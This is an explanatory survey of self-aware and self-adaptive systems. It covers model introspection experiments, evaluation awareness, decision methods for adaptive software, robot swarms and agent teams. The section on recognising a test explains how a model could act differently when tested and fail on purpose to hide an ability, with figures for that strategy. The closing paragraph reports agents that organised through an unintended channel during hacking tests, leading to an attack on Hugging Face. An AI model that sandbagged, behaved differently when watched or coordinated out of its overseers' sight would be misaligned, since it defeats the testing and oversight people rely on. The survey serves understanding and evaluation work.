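Training can improve a model's ability to predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches the outcome. In a simulated text environment, the agent's confidence became a usable early warning of failure without any loss of task success. The agent mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than which of several attempts at the same task would go wrong. This helps in deciding whether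 to start a repair, but much less in deciding whether to trust a finished one. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes mainly from two text environments and a model with seven billion parameters, and results from a third environment were inconclusive.

### Describing learned behaviour

A model's dispositions are patterns in what it does, such as a preference for risky bets. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models could describe dispositions they had acquired in training, even though no training example described them. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three experiments from that study with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

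In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples that always chose a larger, uncertain reward over a safe one. They then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. In the second, they trained a model to write insecure code and then asked it how secure its code was. In the third, they trained a model to play a game in which it had to get a person to say a secret word without saying the word first. They then asked the model which word it wanted the user to say.

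Every answer in the risk experiment was classed as self-aware, as were 85 per cent in the code experiment and 56 or 66 per cent in the word game, depending on the secret word. These figures come from models in which training had changed only a small add-on to a single layer. The researchers also produced nearly the same answers without changing the model's parameters, by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations.

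This suggests that a model could describe its behaviour correctly without observing itself. A pattern that pushes its calculations towards risk would favour both the gamble in a choice between bets and the word "risk" in an answer about preferences, so the description would match the behaviour. In line with this, the patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in the other's experiment produced few correct self-descriptions. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may have adopted separate "self-aware personas" for each subject instead of acquiring a general ability to describe themselves.

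Comparing a model with an equally informed outsider gives better evidence of knowledge specific to that model. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict that behaviour from the same data. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too. A model could do this by running through the hypothetical situation internally and reading off the result, as a person might predict their reply by imagining the question. That would be useful self-knowledge, but it would not require the model to represent its own workings.

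### Reports on internal states

To test whether a model can report on its workings, researchers need to know its internal state. While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. They showed the model labelled examples from each group and found that it could label new sentences. They took this as a sign that the model had access to its own activations.

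*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the model's original success: it could have come from the text alone. A basic classifier given only the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. A related experiment used labels that still described the model's activations but had no link to the meaning of the sentences. On these labels, the model did little better than always choosing the more common one.

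Researchers can avoid this problem by putting something into the activations that is absent from the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread", for example, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference, *v*, is a pattern that represents bread. In a later run he added it to the activations *h*:

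*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength. In the prompt, the model was told that researchers might inject a "thought" and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and named the concept correctly. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

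At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result, because the same injections did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the reply denied any injected thought and then added that the ocean was calm. Lindsey warns that the details models add, such as how the injected thought feels, may be invented.

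Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to how far an agent's account of its actions can be trusted. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before that reply, the model described the word as intended. Its account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text, so someone who altered those activations could alter the account.

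Singh and colleagues accept that the models' reports in the injection experiment depend on their activations, but they question what the models are detecting. An injection was the only unusual event in Lindsey's trials, so a model that detected only that something was odd would answer the yes-or-no question equally well. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered a separate answer for manipulated text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. These trials don't show how Claude would do, because researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter its activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also argue that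 models detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked inside open models for the parts that detect injections. In Gemma 3 27B, they found features in the layers just after the injection that respond to many kinds of disturbance. These features suppress features in later layers that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The circuit is missing from the version of the model not yet trained as an assistant. That version reported an injection in about 42 per cent of trials without one, roughly as often as in trials with one.

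In tests of copies of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from each stage of training, the ability to report internal states appeared only after the model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the answers without the comparison did not produce it. Developers may thus add or remove this ability without intending to. In Gemma, disabling the mechanism behind refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but the model also made false reports in 7.3 per cent of trials without an injection.

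Together, these experiments support the modest conclusion that some models contain a mechanism that responds to disturbances in their activations and can influence what they report. If this mechanism responds to many kinds of disturbance, an odd prompt could also trigger it, which would fit Singh and colleagues' account.

### What a model can put into words

If reports can depend on activations, it matters which ones. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identified the pattern of activations that makes a model more likely to produce a given word, immediately or later, for each word in its vocabulary. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to find patterns that make a word available across contexts. They call the states that can be built from a few of these patterns the J-space.

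In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for soccer was strongly active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced it with an equally strong pattern for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers had selected the patterns for their effect on words, which makes this result less surprising. They therefore took full representations of concepts, recorded in much the same way as Lindsey's, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation. Swapping it still moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally strong swap of the remainder. Similarly, in the injection experiment, the remainder no longer affected the sport-style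 answers when the researchers stopped it from reactivating the concept's J-space pattern.

The model's reports thus draw on a small part of what it computes, and it can use information outside that part. In one case the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared among the active patterns only when the researchers asked when the events took place. An agent's account of a decision could therefore look honest and be partly accurate, yet leave out whatever determined the decision. Engineers can use such an account to decide where to look for a fault, but they need other evidence to rule one out.

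### Recognising a test

Before releasing a model, developers place it in artificial situations to test, for example, whether it would leak confidential data. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run.

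A model's awareness of being tested distorts the results only if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the worst case, it never leaks data in situations it recognises as tests. If such a model leaks data in 10 per cent of the situations it treats as real and recognises 2 per cent of the tests, its measured leak rate will be 9.8 per cent. If a later version recognises 20.6 per cent, the measured rate falls to 7.9 per cent. The new version looks about a fifth safer, although it leaks just as often in real use. A version that recognised 90 per cent of the tests would have a measured rate of 1 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this error.

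To correct for this, developers would need a good estimate of how often a model recognises tests, and that is difficult to get. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well leading models distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The tests include the kinds that developers now report in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Changing which model produced the records of real use can alter which models rank as most aware. The wording of the question also matters, because a prompt that works well on one model can give near-random results on another. The rates of test recognition in system cards are therefore hard to compare between developers, or even between one developer's successive models if the method has changed.

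A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" active in the J-space during safety tests. Removing these patterns could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before. As a check, developers can repeat a test with these patterns suppressed and compare the results. But the method for finding the patterns works with single words and captures the J-space only approximately, so it may miss some forms of recognition.

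A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. To do this convincingly, it must predict how often it would succeed if it tried. Suppose a model aims for a score of 50 per cent and expects to solve 90 per cent of the tasks it tries to solve. It will try about 56 per cent of the tasks and fail the rest on purpose. If it solves only 60 per cent of those it tries, it will score about 33 per cent. Barkan and colleagues argue that models are currently overconfident enough that one using this strategy would fall noticeably short of its target. Training an agent to make more accurate forecasts would help it decide when to call a person, but would also make deliberate failure harder for testers to detect.

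## How a system chooses among its options

A system's knowledge of itself is useful only if it leads to better choices. In the MAPE-K loop, the managing system chooses during the analysis and planning steps. It discards options that break a constraint and ranks the rest by their predicted results, as with the bridge drone. It must also check whether the gain from the best option outweighs the drawbacks of switching to it.

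Suppose a network of battery-powered sensors must lose fewer than 10 per cent of its data packets while using as little energy as possible. The software predicts the following results for each cycle of operation.

| Option | Packets lost | Energy used | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 10 units | No |
| B | 9% | 13 units | Yes |
| C | 4% | 16 units | Yes |

The software discards A, which uses the least energy but breaks the limit, and chooses B, which uses less energy than C. But if the predicted loss for B is two percentage points too low, the network will lose 11 per cent of its packets, and C would have been the right choice. The software could guard against such errors by accepting only options with a predicted loss below 8 per cent. It would then choose C and use about 23 per cent more energy than with B, even in cycles when the prediction for B was correct.

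Switching also uses energy. If the network is running C and a change to B would save 3 units per cycle, but sending the new settings to all the sensors would use 12 units, the savings would take four cycles to make up for the switch. If radio interference usually changes the predictions within three cycles, the network should stay with C.

The limit on packet loss is a threshold goal, and minimising energy is an optimisation goal. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues, 2022) adds set-point goals, which require a value to stay within a narrow range around a target. The paper's software applies the threshold and set-point goals first, then ranks the remaining options by the optimisation goal, as in the example.

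### Four ways to decide

Engineers mainly use four methods, sometimes in combination.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Current readings and a list of conditions with actions | The action attached to the matching condition | Situations that no rule covers, or rules that conflict |
| Utility function | Predictions for each option and a weight for each goal | A score for each option | Weights that misstate what people want |
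| Probabilistic model checking | A model with current probabilities, and a requirement | The probability that an option meets the requirement | Outdated probabilities, or a model too large to check in time |
| Feedback control | A target, a measurement and a model of how a setting affects it | A new value for the setting | A system that responds differently from the model |

A rule for the sensor network might switch it to C whenever the measured loss exceeds 10 per cent. The rule needs no predictions and runs almost instantly. However, it acts only after the network has broken the limit, and it never selects B.

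A utility function combines the goals into one number. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe rules and utility functions as ways to state what a system should achieve while leaving it some freedom in how to do so. For the sensor network, the software could minimise

cost = energy + *w* × loss

where *w* is the number of units of energy that one percentage point of loss is worth. The costs are then 10 + 12*w* for A, 13 + 9*w* for B and 16 + 4*w* for C. A has the lowest cost if *w* is below 0.75, and C has the lowest if *w* is above it. No value of *w* makes B the best option, although B is the right answer under the original goals. A weighted sum can't replace a firm limit, so the software should apply the limit first and use the utility function only on the options that pass.

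Both the limit and the utility function depend on predictions, which the software can obtain by probabilistic model checking. A program called a model checker uses the states and probabilities in a Markov model to calculate how likely the system is to reach a given state, such as "packet lost". In a very small model of option B, a sensor sends 80 per cent of its packets along a route that loses 8 per cent of them, and the rest along a route that loses 13 per cent. The total loss is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 13, or 9 per cent. If interference raises the loss on the first route to 10.5 per cent, the total becomes 11 per cent. The managing system therefore has to update the probabilities and repeat the check while the network runs. QoSMOS, which Radu Calinescu and others published in 2011, is a well-known example of this approach for software assembled from separate services.

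An exact calculation can take too long when the model has many states. Weyns and colleagues instead use statistical model checking, which simulates the model many times and counts the lost packets to produce an estimate with a stated accuracy. To estimate a 9 per cent packet loss to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, the software must simulate about 3,100 packets for each option it considers.

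Feedback control doesn't need a list of options. A controller measures how far the system is from its target and adjusts a setting accordingly. Let *e*ₖ be the measured packet loss minus the target in cycle *k*, and let *u*ₖ be the transmission power. A simple controller computes

*u*ₖ₊₁ = *u*ₖ + *Ke*ₖ

where engineers choose *K*. If each extra unit of power reduces the loss by *g* points, the error changes as follows:

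*e*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *gK*)*e*ₖ

The error shrinks towards zero from any starting value whenever *gK* is between 0 and 2. This is a stability guarantee. With a target of 8 per cent, a starting loss of 12 per cent, *g* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, the error halves in each cycle, from 4 points to 2 and then 1. But if a unit of power actually reduces the loss by 5 points rather than 1, *gK* is 2.5 and the loss swings from 12 per cent to 2 and then to 17. The mathematics is still correct, but the guarantee no longer applies because the model's value of *g* is wrong.

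Engineers also care how the system reaches its target. Settling time is the time between detecting a need to adapt and reaching the desired state, and overshoot is how far the system goes past its target. Li and colleagues, in their survey of generative AI for self-adaptive systems, say such controllers are difficult to use in software because it is hard to write equations that describe how a program behaves, and hard to translate requirements such as cost into properties such as overshoot.

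A controller can settle and still provide poor service. Salama, Bahsoon and Buyya (2019), in *Architectural Stability Reasoning using Self-Awareness Principles*, distinguish an adaptation process that converges from a quality of service that stays within set tolerances. The sensor network's controller could settle on a transmission power that keeps packet loss on target while packets arrive too late.

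### Reducing the number of options

The sensor example has three options, but real networks have far more. DeltaIoT, for example, is a network of small wireless devices on a university campus in Leuven, Belgium, that collect data from access, occupancy and temperature sensors. The devices pass the data to one another in packets until it reaches a central gateway. A device with two possible next stops can send 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its packets to one and the rest to the other, so three such devices have 6³, or 216, combinations.

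The software keeps the number of combinations down to 216 by setting each device's transmission power from the current signal quality before it lists the options. If it also tried all 15 power levels on each of the network's 15 devices, there would be 15¹⁵ (about 438 quadrillion) times as many combinations.

Even a reduced set of options may take too long to analyse, so Weyns and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which ones are worth checking in each cycle. Their method is called DLASeR+.

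1. The neural network predicts which options will meet the threshold and set-point goals, and ranks those options by the optimisation goal.
2. A statistical model checker analyses the options in that order and stops at the first one that meets the threshold and set-point goals. If none does, the system uses a preset fallback option.
3. The model checker also analyses a random 5 per cent of the options it has not yet checked.
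4. The neural network continues training on all the new results, so that it can follow changes in traffic and interference.

This arrangement limits the harm from the neural network's mistakes. If the network recommends an option that loses too many packets, the model checker rejects that option. If the network leaves out a good option, the system may choose a slightly worse one. The random sample allows the network to correct such omissions in later cycles.

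Weyns and colleagues tested DLASeR+ in a simulator based on field measurements, using the original network and a larger one with 37 devices and 4,096 options. They compared it with a system that analysed every option. The first two rows of the table are for keeping packet loss below 10 per cent and latency below 5 per cent while minimising energy use. The last row is for a different combination of goals that included minimising packet loss.

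| Result | 216 options | 4,096 options |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in analysis and learning time | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| Increase in median energy use | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Increase in median packet loss when minimising it | 0.57 points | 0.62 points |

For the larger network, the time per decision falls from about 11 minutes to 37 seconds. Most of the remaining time is spent checking the random sample, which contains 5 per cent of the options, so the saving cannot exceed 95 per cent. The increase in packet loss is small in absolute terms, but it is about a tenth of the 6.33 per cent loss that the full analysis achieved.

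These results don't show that the network always stayed within its limits. Weyns and colleagues count a threshold goal as met if the median over 230 cycles is within the limit, and in some cycles no available option met the thresholds. They also tested only one kind of application, but *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023) applies simpler learning methods to a simulated service-based system with 13,500 options, so the approach extends to at least one other kind of software.

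### Language models as planners

In all these methods, engineers decide in advance what the software can measure and change. A language model can also use information in ordinary text, such as error messages and the documentation of a service. Li and colleagues describe several ways to use this ability in analysis and planning. A language model can generate a plan directly, exchange messages about it with models assigned other roles, or store successful plans for reuse. It can also support a conventional planner, for example by removing irrelevant rooms from a robot's search before the planner looks for a route.

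In *POLARIS*, Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a managing system around a language model. The language model can look up past episodes and use a statistical model to predict an action's effect. If response times get too long, fast rules take over and add a server or reduce the website's optional content. A second language model periodically revises the first one's instructions and the thresholds.

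The main test used SWIM, a simulated website whose traffic follows a recorded pattern. The software could run up to three servers and choose what share of responses included optional content. A new server took 60 seconds to start, so a good planner had to request one before the existing servers became overloaded. A utility score combined the results, and higher scores were better. The table compares POLARIS with several other methods, including two sets of fixed rules.

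| Method | Late responses | Responses with optional content | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 6.2% | 95.1% | 5,445 |
| POLARIS with GPT-OSS | 5.4% | 89.1% | 5,406 |
| CobRA (predictive control) | 3.3% | 89.0% | 5,378 |
| PLA (planning with a probabilistic model) | 0.6% | 69.1% | 5,306 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash | 6.0% | 94.4% | 5,294 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Pro | 4.9% | 85.3% | 5,093 |
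| Reactive 1 (rules) | 28.8% | 91.1% | 2,647 |
| Reactive 2 (rules) | 35.1% | 88.3% | 1,740 |

The figures support a weaker claim than Pandey and colleagues' conclusion that POLARIS consistently outperforms existing methods. The best version scored only 1.2 per cent higher than CobRA, and two of the four versions scored below both CobRA and PLA. All four also produced more late responses than CobRA or PLA. The figures for those two methods come from an earlier study, which makes small differences harder to interpret. POLARIS clearly beat the simple rules, and its developers did not have to write a detailed mathematical model of the website.

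Much of its performance came from the parts around the language model. When the researchers removed the fast rules and the second model, and gave Gemini Flash the data automatically instead of on request, utility fell to 4,131 and 18 per cent of responses were late.

In a second test, POLARIS switched between image-recognition models of different speeds. It switched 112 times, compared with 865 for an existing method, and its median response time was 27 per cent shorter. But the models' average confidence fell from 0.729 to 0.688, so POLARIS may have gained some of that speed by giving up accuracy.

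### Checking a language model's plan

POLARIS took about 7.5 seconds to reach a decision, which is acceptable when a server takes a minute to start but far too slow for a drone responding to a gust. A language model can also invent an option, such as a command the system doesn't have, and may give different answers to the same input. Li and colleagues consider invented content especially serious when the model's output directly controls a running system, because nobody reviews it first.

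One remedy is to check each plan before using it. The check in the POLARIS experiments covered only fixed limits, such as the maximum number of servers. It would stop a request for a fourth server, but it would let the system shut down a server just before a rush of visitors. To catch that mistake, the software would have to use a formal model to predict the plan's consequences. Pandey and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

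In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a language model writes a list of rules that the system can use many times, and a model checker called PRISM calculates how the rules would perform in the worst case. The main task is to steer a simulated robot across a grid to three goals in order. The robot has a 30 per cent chance of slipping sideways on each move. It must reach each goal with at least 80 per cent probability and, on the way to each one, avoid a moving obstacle with at least 70 per cent probability.

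If a list of rules fails, the language model receives examples of where and why. In one case, a rule allowed the robot to move down even though it could slip into the obstacle's path. The model then added a condition that excluded all moves with that risk, and the condition also applied on other maps. The model may use only a fixed vocabulary of conditions and actions, so the software can automatically reject any command outside it. Once a list has passed, the system runs the same rules each time, which prevents inconsistent answers.

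When Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the rules, PRISM verified them on about 90 per cent of new maps, many of them larger than any the model had seen. The best competing method, which learned by trial and error, reached 77 per cent on randomly generated maps and 60 per cent on maps with a regular layout. The checks were essential, because without feedback or repair the language model's first answers passed on an average of at most half the maps it had been given when writing them.

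This process also avoids most of the delay. Writing and repairing a list took a median of 808 seconds, but checking a stored one on a new map took 2.7 seconds. In three sequences of 12 tasks, stored lists were enough for about 85 per cent of tasks. For a single map, however, PRISM could compute a plan faster than the language model could produce one. With maps of 14 by 14 squares, a list had to be used on about three to make up for the time spent writing it.

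The method does not always find a plan that passes. In 50-move and 100-move games of a version of Pac-Man, no list kept the risk of being caught within the required limit, and neither did any of the competing methods the researchers checked. The system can postpone a task if it has no verified plan, but a drone already in the air would need a fallback controller.

PRISM also verifies a plan only against the model it is given. If the real robot slips more often than it does in the model, a verified plan may still fail. In the sensor network, a model checker using the old interference measurements would calculate a loss of 9 per cent for option B and approve it, regardless of who or what proposed it.

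## How groups reorganise without a central controller

The DeltaIoT sensor network has one managing system, which compares options for all its devices together. Other groups have no central controller and change their structure through self-organisation, as the bridge drones do when neighbours agree which spans each will take over. A computer on the ground might divide the spans in the same way by sending every drone a new route, but that would be central planning.

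*Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (Gill, 2018) distinguishes self-organisation, in which components join or leave a system, from self-configuration, in which the system changes its parameters. Self-organisation also differs from emergence, in which a group has a property that none of its members has alone. For example, a gas has a pressure that no single molecule has, but it doesn't organise itself. Two drones that agree to swap spans change the team's structure without giving the team any new property.

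Engineers do without a central controller mainly for reasons of scale and speed. Esterle and Brown (2020), in *I Think Therefore You Are*, expect central control to become infeasible as the number of devices grows, and point out that a device in a fast-changing situation may not be able to wait for the controller's reply. A central controller is also a single point of failure. Self-organised groups are hard to design, though, because engineers program the individual machines but want a certain behaviour from the whole group.

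In biology, local rules can produce order on a larger scale. In a reaction-diffusion process, one substance stimulates its own production and that of a second substance, which suppresses the first and spreads further. A small chance peak of the first substance grows, while the second prevents other peaks from forming close by. This produces regularly spaced spots, although no cell contains a plan of the pattern. *Morphogenesis in robot swarms* (Slavkov, Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues, 2018) describes a swarm of 300 real robots modelled on the growth of living forms. The robots had no information about their positions and interacted only with their neighbours, yet they formed shapes that could withstand damage.

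### Dividing work by thresholds

A simple rule for dividing work comes from models of ants and other social insects. Each unit senses the demand *s* for a task and has its own threshold *θ*. It takes the task with probability

*P* = *s*ⁿ / (*s*ⁿ + *θ*ⁿ)

where *n* sets how sharply the unit responds as demand passes its threshold. Suppose that *s* is the number of requests for photographs waiting for a team of drones, and that *n* is 2. With four requests waiting, a fully charged drone with a threshold of 2 takes one with probability 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8. A drone with a low battery and a threshold of 8 does so with probability 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2.

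With this rule, a team can also make up for a lost member. Suppose one drone has a threshold of 2 and four have a threshold of 8, each active drone completes one request per round, and an average of 1.6 new requests arrive per round. When four requests are waiting, the first drone takes a job with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.2, so the team completes an average of 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 requests per round and the queue stays level. If the first drone fails, the queue grows until the other four work often enough to keep up, without any drone having to notice the failure or assign a replacement. The queue levels off at about 6.5 requests, when each remaining drone takes a job with probability 0.4.

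The team can absorb only a limited number of failures. If two more drones fail, the queue settles at 16 requests and the remaining two each work 80 per cent of the time. If one of those then fails, the last drone can't keep up and the queue grows without end. In a real team, the extra work might also wear out the remaining drones sooner, causing a cascade, in which each failure makes the next more likely.

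A sharp response can make the group oscillate. Suppose ten identical drones have a threshold of 4, *n* is 20, and two requests arrive per round. With five requests waiting, each drone starts with probability 0.99, so nearly all of them take off and clear the queue. With three waiting, the probability is 0.003 and almost none take off. The queue keeps rising and collapsing. If *n* is 2 instead, the queue settles at around two requests, with two drones working on average. Giving the drones different thresholds also helps, because it stops them from all reacting at the same moment.

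The rule doesn't coordinate which drone takes each job either. If four jobs are waiting and the fully charged drone and the low-battery drone decide independently whether to take a particular one, there is a 16 per cent chance that both take it and a 16 per cent chance that neither does. To avoid this, the drones need a way to agree on which one takes the job.

### Cameras that auction what they track

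A group can use an auction to decide which member takes a job before any of them starts it. Lukas Esterle, Peter Lewis, Bernhard Rinner and colleagues applied this to networks of smart cameras, which analyse their own video. One camera at a time is responsible for tracking each person or object, and the cameras trade that responsibility among themselves.

For example, a person is walking out of camera A's view, so tracking them is now worth only 0.2 to A, on a scale that reflects how well a camera can see and recognise them. Camera A invites bids. Camera B, which has a clear view, bids 0.7, and camera C bids 0.5. B wins but pays the second-highest bid, 0.5, in an artificial currency. A gains 0.3 from the sale and B gains 0.2. Since a winner's own bid doesn't set the price, a camera gains nothing by bidding more or less than its real estimate. The selling camera runs the auction, so the network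 needs no central auctioneer.

The cameras start without a map of which views adjoin and learn this from their sales, using a method modelled on the scent trails of ants. Each sale from camera A to camera B strengthens A's link to B, and all links fade over time. If a link loses 10 per cent of its strength per round, it halves in about seven rounds without a sale. The network can therefore adjust when somebody moves a camera or closes a corridor.

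The cameras can use these links to send fewer messages. In a network of 20 cameras, inviting everyone to an auction takes 19 messages. If a camera always invites its three strongest neighbours and invites each of the other 16 with a probability of 5 per cent, it sends 3.8 messages on average, 80 per cent fewer. But if a new door opens and people start to appear in front of one of those 16 cameras, each auction has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. In experiments by Esterle and colleagues, sending fewer invitations reduced communication but tended to make tracking worse, and the best balance depended on the layout.

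Different cameras in the same network may also need different policies. One in a busy entrance hall may benefit from inviting many others, while one at the end of a corridor has a single useful neighbour. Lewis describes how cameras that learned from their own observations came to differ from one another. In simulations, he and his colleagues found that networks could balance tracking and communication more efficiently when each camera learned its own policy than when all used the same one. But because the cameras then differ, an engineer can't learn how all of them behave by examining one.

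### Robots that form temporary hierarchies

Some groups use a central controller only when they need one. In 2017 Marco Dorigo's laboratory in Brussels and others demonstrated "mergeable nervous systems", in which robots that physically joined came under the control of one of them. The robots could separate again or remove a faulty member, including the one in control.

*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to robots that communicate wirelessly. Each robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one and invites any robot that comes into view to join it. The two compare a quality value and other attributes to decide whether one will become the other's parent. As groups merge, they form a tree with a single brain at the top. Sensor information passes up the tree and instructions pass down, and each robot communicates only with its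 direct neighbours. A robot can steer around a small obstacle by itself, but passes information up the tree when the whole group may have to respond.

In one experiment, the robots had to choose the wider of two openings in a wall. A robot that received information about both sides of an opening left its parent and raised its quality value according to the opening's width. It then competed to recruit the others, and the swarm regrouped around the robot that had first detected the wider opening. In another experiment, part of the group split off to search for a missing robot, recruited it and rejoined the rest.

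The journal version by Zhu and colleagues (2024) reports these missions with eight real robots, some driving and some flying, and with up to 65 in simulation. The robots completed every trial. The researchers also tested how the groups coped with failures.

| Failure | Group tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The brain stops | Real robots | Another robot takes over immediately |
| Several robots stop and have no replacements | 8 real robots, 5 trials | The robots still connected continue if at least one of each type works |
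| Each robot has a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of stopping | 65 simulated robots, 50 trials for each probability | The available robots regroup in every trial |
| All robots lose vision or communication for 30 seconds | 65 simulated robots, 50 trials for each fault | The group re-forms in every trial and leaves at most three robots behind |

A robot's place in the tree affects how much harm its failure does. When a flying robot failed, some of the ground robots below it lost their connection to the group, but when a ground robot failed, the others stayed connected.

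Size was another limit. In simulations, groups of up to 125 robots always formed within the time allowed, but about 5 per cent of trials with 125 to 220 robots failed, as did about 20 per cent with 220 to 250. The number of messages per robot levelled off as the groups grew, so communication was not the limiting factor. Errors in position did increase, partly because each robot reacts to the movement of the one before it. The researchers proved that these errors stay bounded if the robots measure distances perfectly, but warn that in a large group, lost messages and frequent changes of speed by the brain would make the errors build up and limit how well the group could manoeuvre.

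In all these tests, the faulty robots stopped or lost contact. A robot that kept working but reported false information could do more damage. If it greatly overestimated the width of an opening, for example, the recruitment rule would favour it as the new brain.

A later experiment shows how one mistake can spread through such a hierarchy. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) gave robots a program for moving forward in a square formation but none for avoiding obstacles. When the group got stuck, the brain sent its sensor data to the language model DeepSeek R1 and asked it to improve the code. The brain installed the new code and passed it to its neighbours, which passed it on. This worked in a demonstration with six real robots and in 17 of 20 simulated trials with 34 robots. In the other three trials, the new code removed the mechanism that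 let the brain detect when other robots were stuck, and the group left some of them behind. Zhu and colleagues suggest separating the code that a language model may change from the code it may not. *Auto-HSI* (2026) has since used code generated in this way to give people personalised control of a swarm.

### Local freedom within global limits

In organic computing, the layer that supervises a self-organising system has an observer and a controller. The observer summarises what the group is doing, and the controller adjusts the group's parameters when the summary shows a problem. Gill describes a four-layer version.

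- **Layer 0** does the productive work. Its behaviour must be observable, its performance measurable and some of its parameters adjustable. It keeps running if the layers above it fail.
- **Layer 1** matches the current situation to a set of existing rules and applies the best one. If no rule matches exactly, it uses the most promising rule for a similar situation. It also evaluates the results and learns which rules work best.
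- **Layer 2** searches for new rules when layer 1 meets an unknown situation. It can try them out in a simulation before it adds them to layer 1's set.
- **Layer 3** lets people set goals and connects the system to its neighbours.

In the example of the ten oscillating drones, the observer would see the number of active drones swing between zero and ten. The controller could then lower *n* from 20 to 2 for all of them, and the swings would die down. The drones would still choose their own jobs, so the team would continue to work if the controller failed.

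The separation between layers 1 and 2 also limits the risk from learning, because the running system uses only rules from its existing set while the search for new ones takes place elsewhere. But this protection depends on the simulation, and a new rule that works there may still fail in the real group, as with the verified robot plans discussed earlier.

The observer can detect only the problems that its summary reveals. If it counts active drones but not the distances between them, it will miss a risk of collision. Its information may also arrive late. The controller may then react to a surge that is already over, and the correction can make the next swing larger. An observer that needs data from every member also brings back some of the communication load that the engineers wanted to avoid.

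### Agent teams that choose their own roles

Teams of language-model agents often have fixed roles, such as planner, programmer and reviewer, with a central agent that assigns the work. AgentNet, which Yingxuan Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the central agent. An agent that receives a task can carry it out, split it up or pass it to another agent. The network strengthens links between agents that lead to good results and weakens others. Each agent also stores examples of its past work and uses them in similar tasks, so the agents gradually specialise. Yang and colleagues reported that AgentNet was more accurate than a single agent or a centrally managed team.

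A network like this could also amplify early luck. Suppose two agents are equally good at programming, but the first happens to succeed at its first three tasks and the second fails one. If the network then sends most programming tasks to the first agent, that agent gains more examples and improves, while the second gets few chances to show its ability. Occasionally assigning tasks at random would reduce this effect, much as the cameras sometimes invite unfamiliar neighbours. The agents in such a network reorganise themselves, whereas other methods use a separate program to search for a better workflow.

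AgentNet's developers chose how its agents could communicate, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI organised themselves through a channel that nobody had intended them to have. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and the tests led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the events with the chief scientist of Redwood Research and reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

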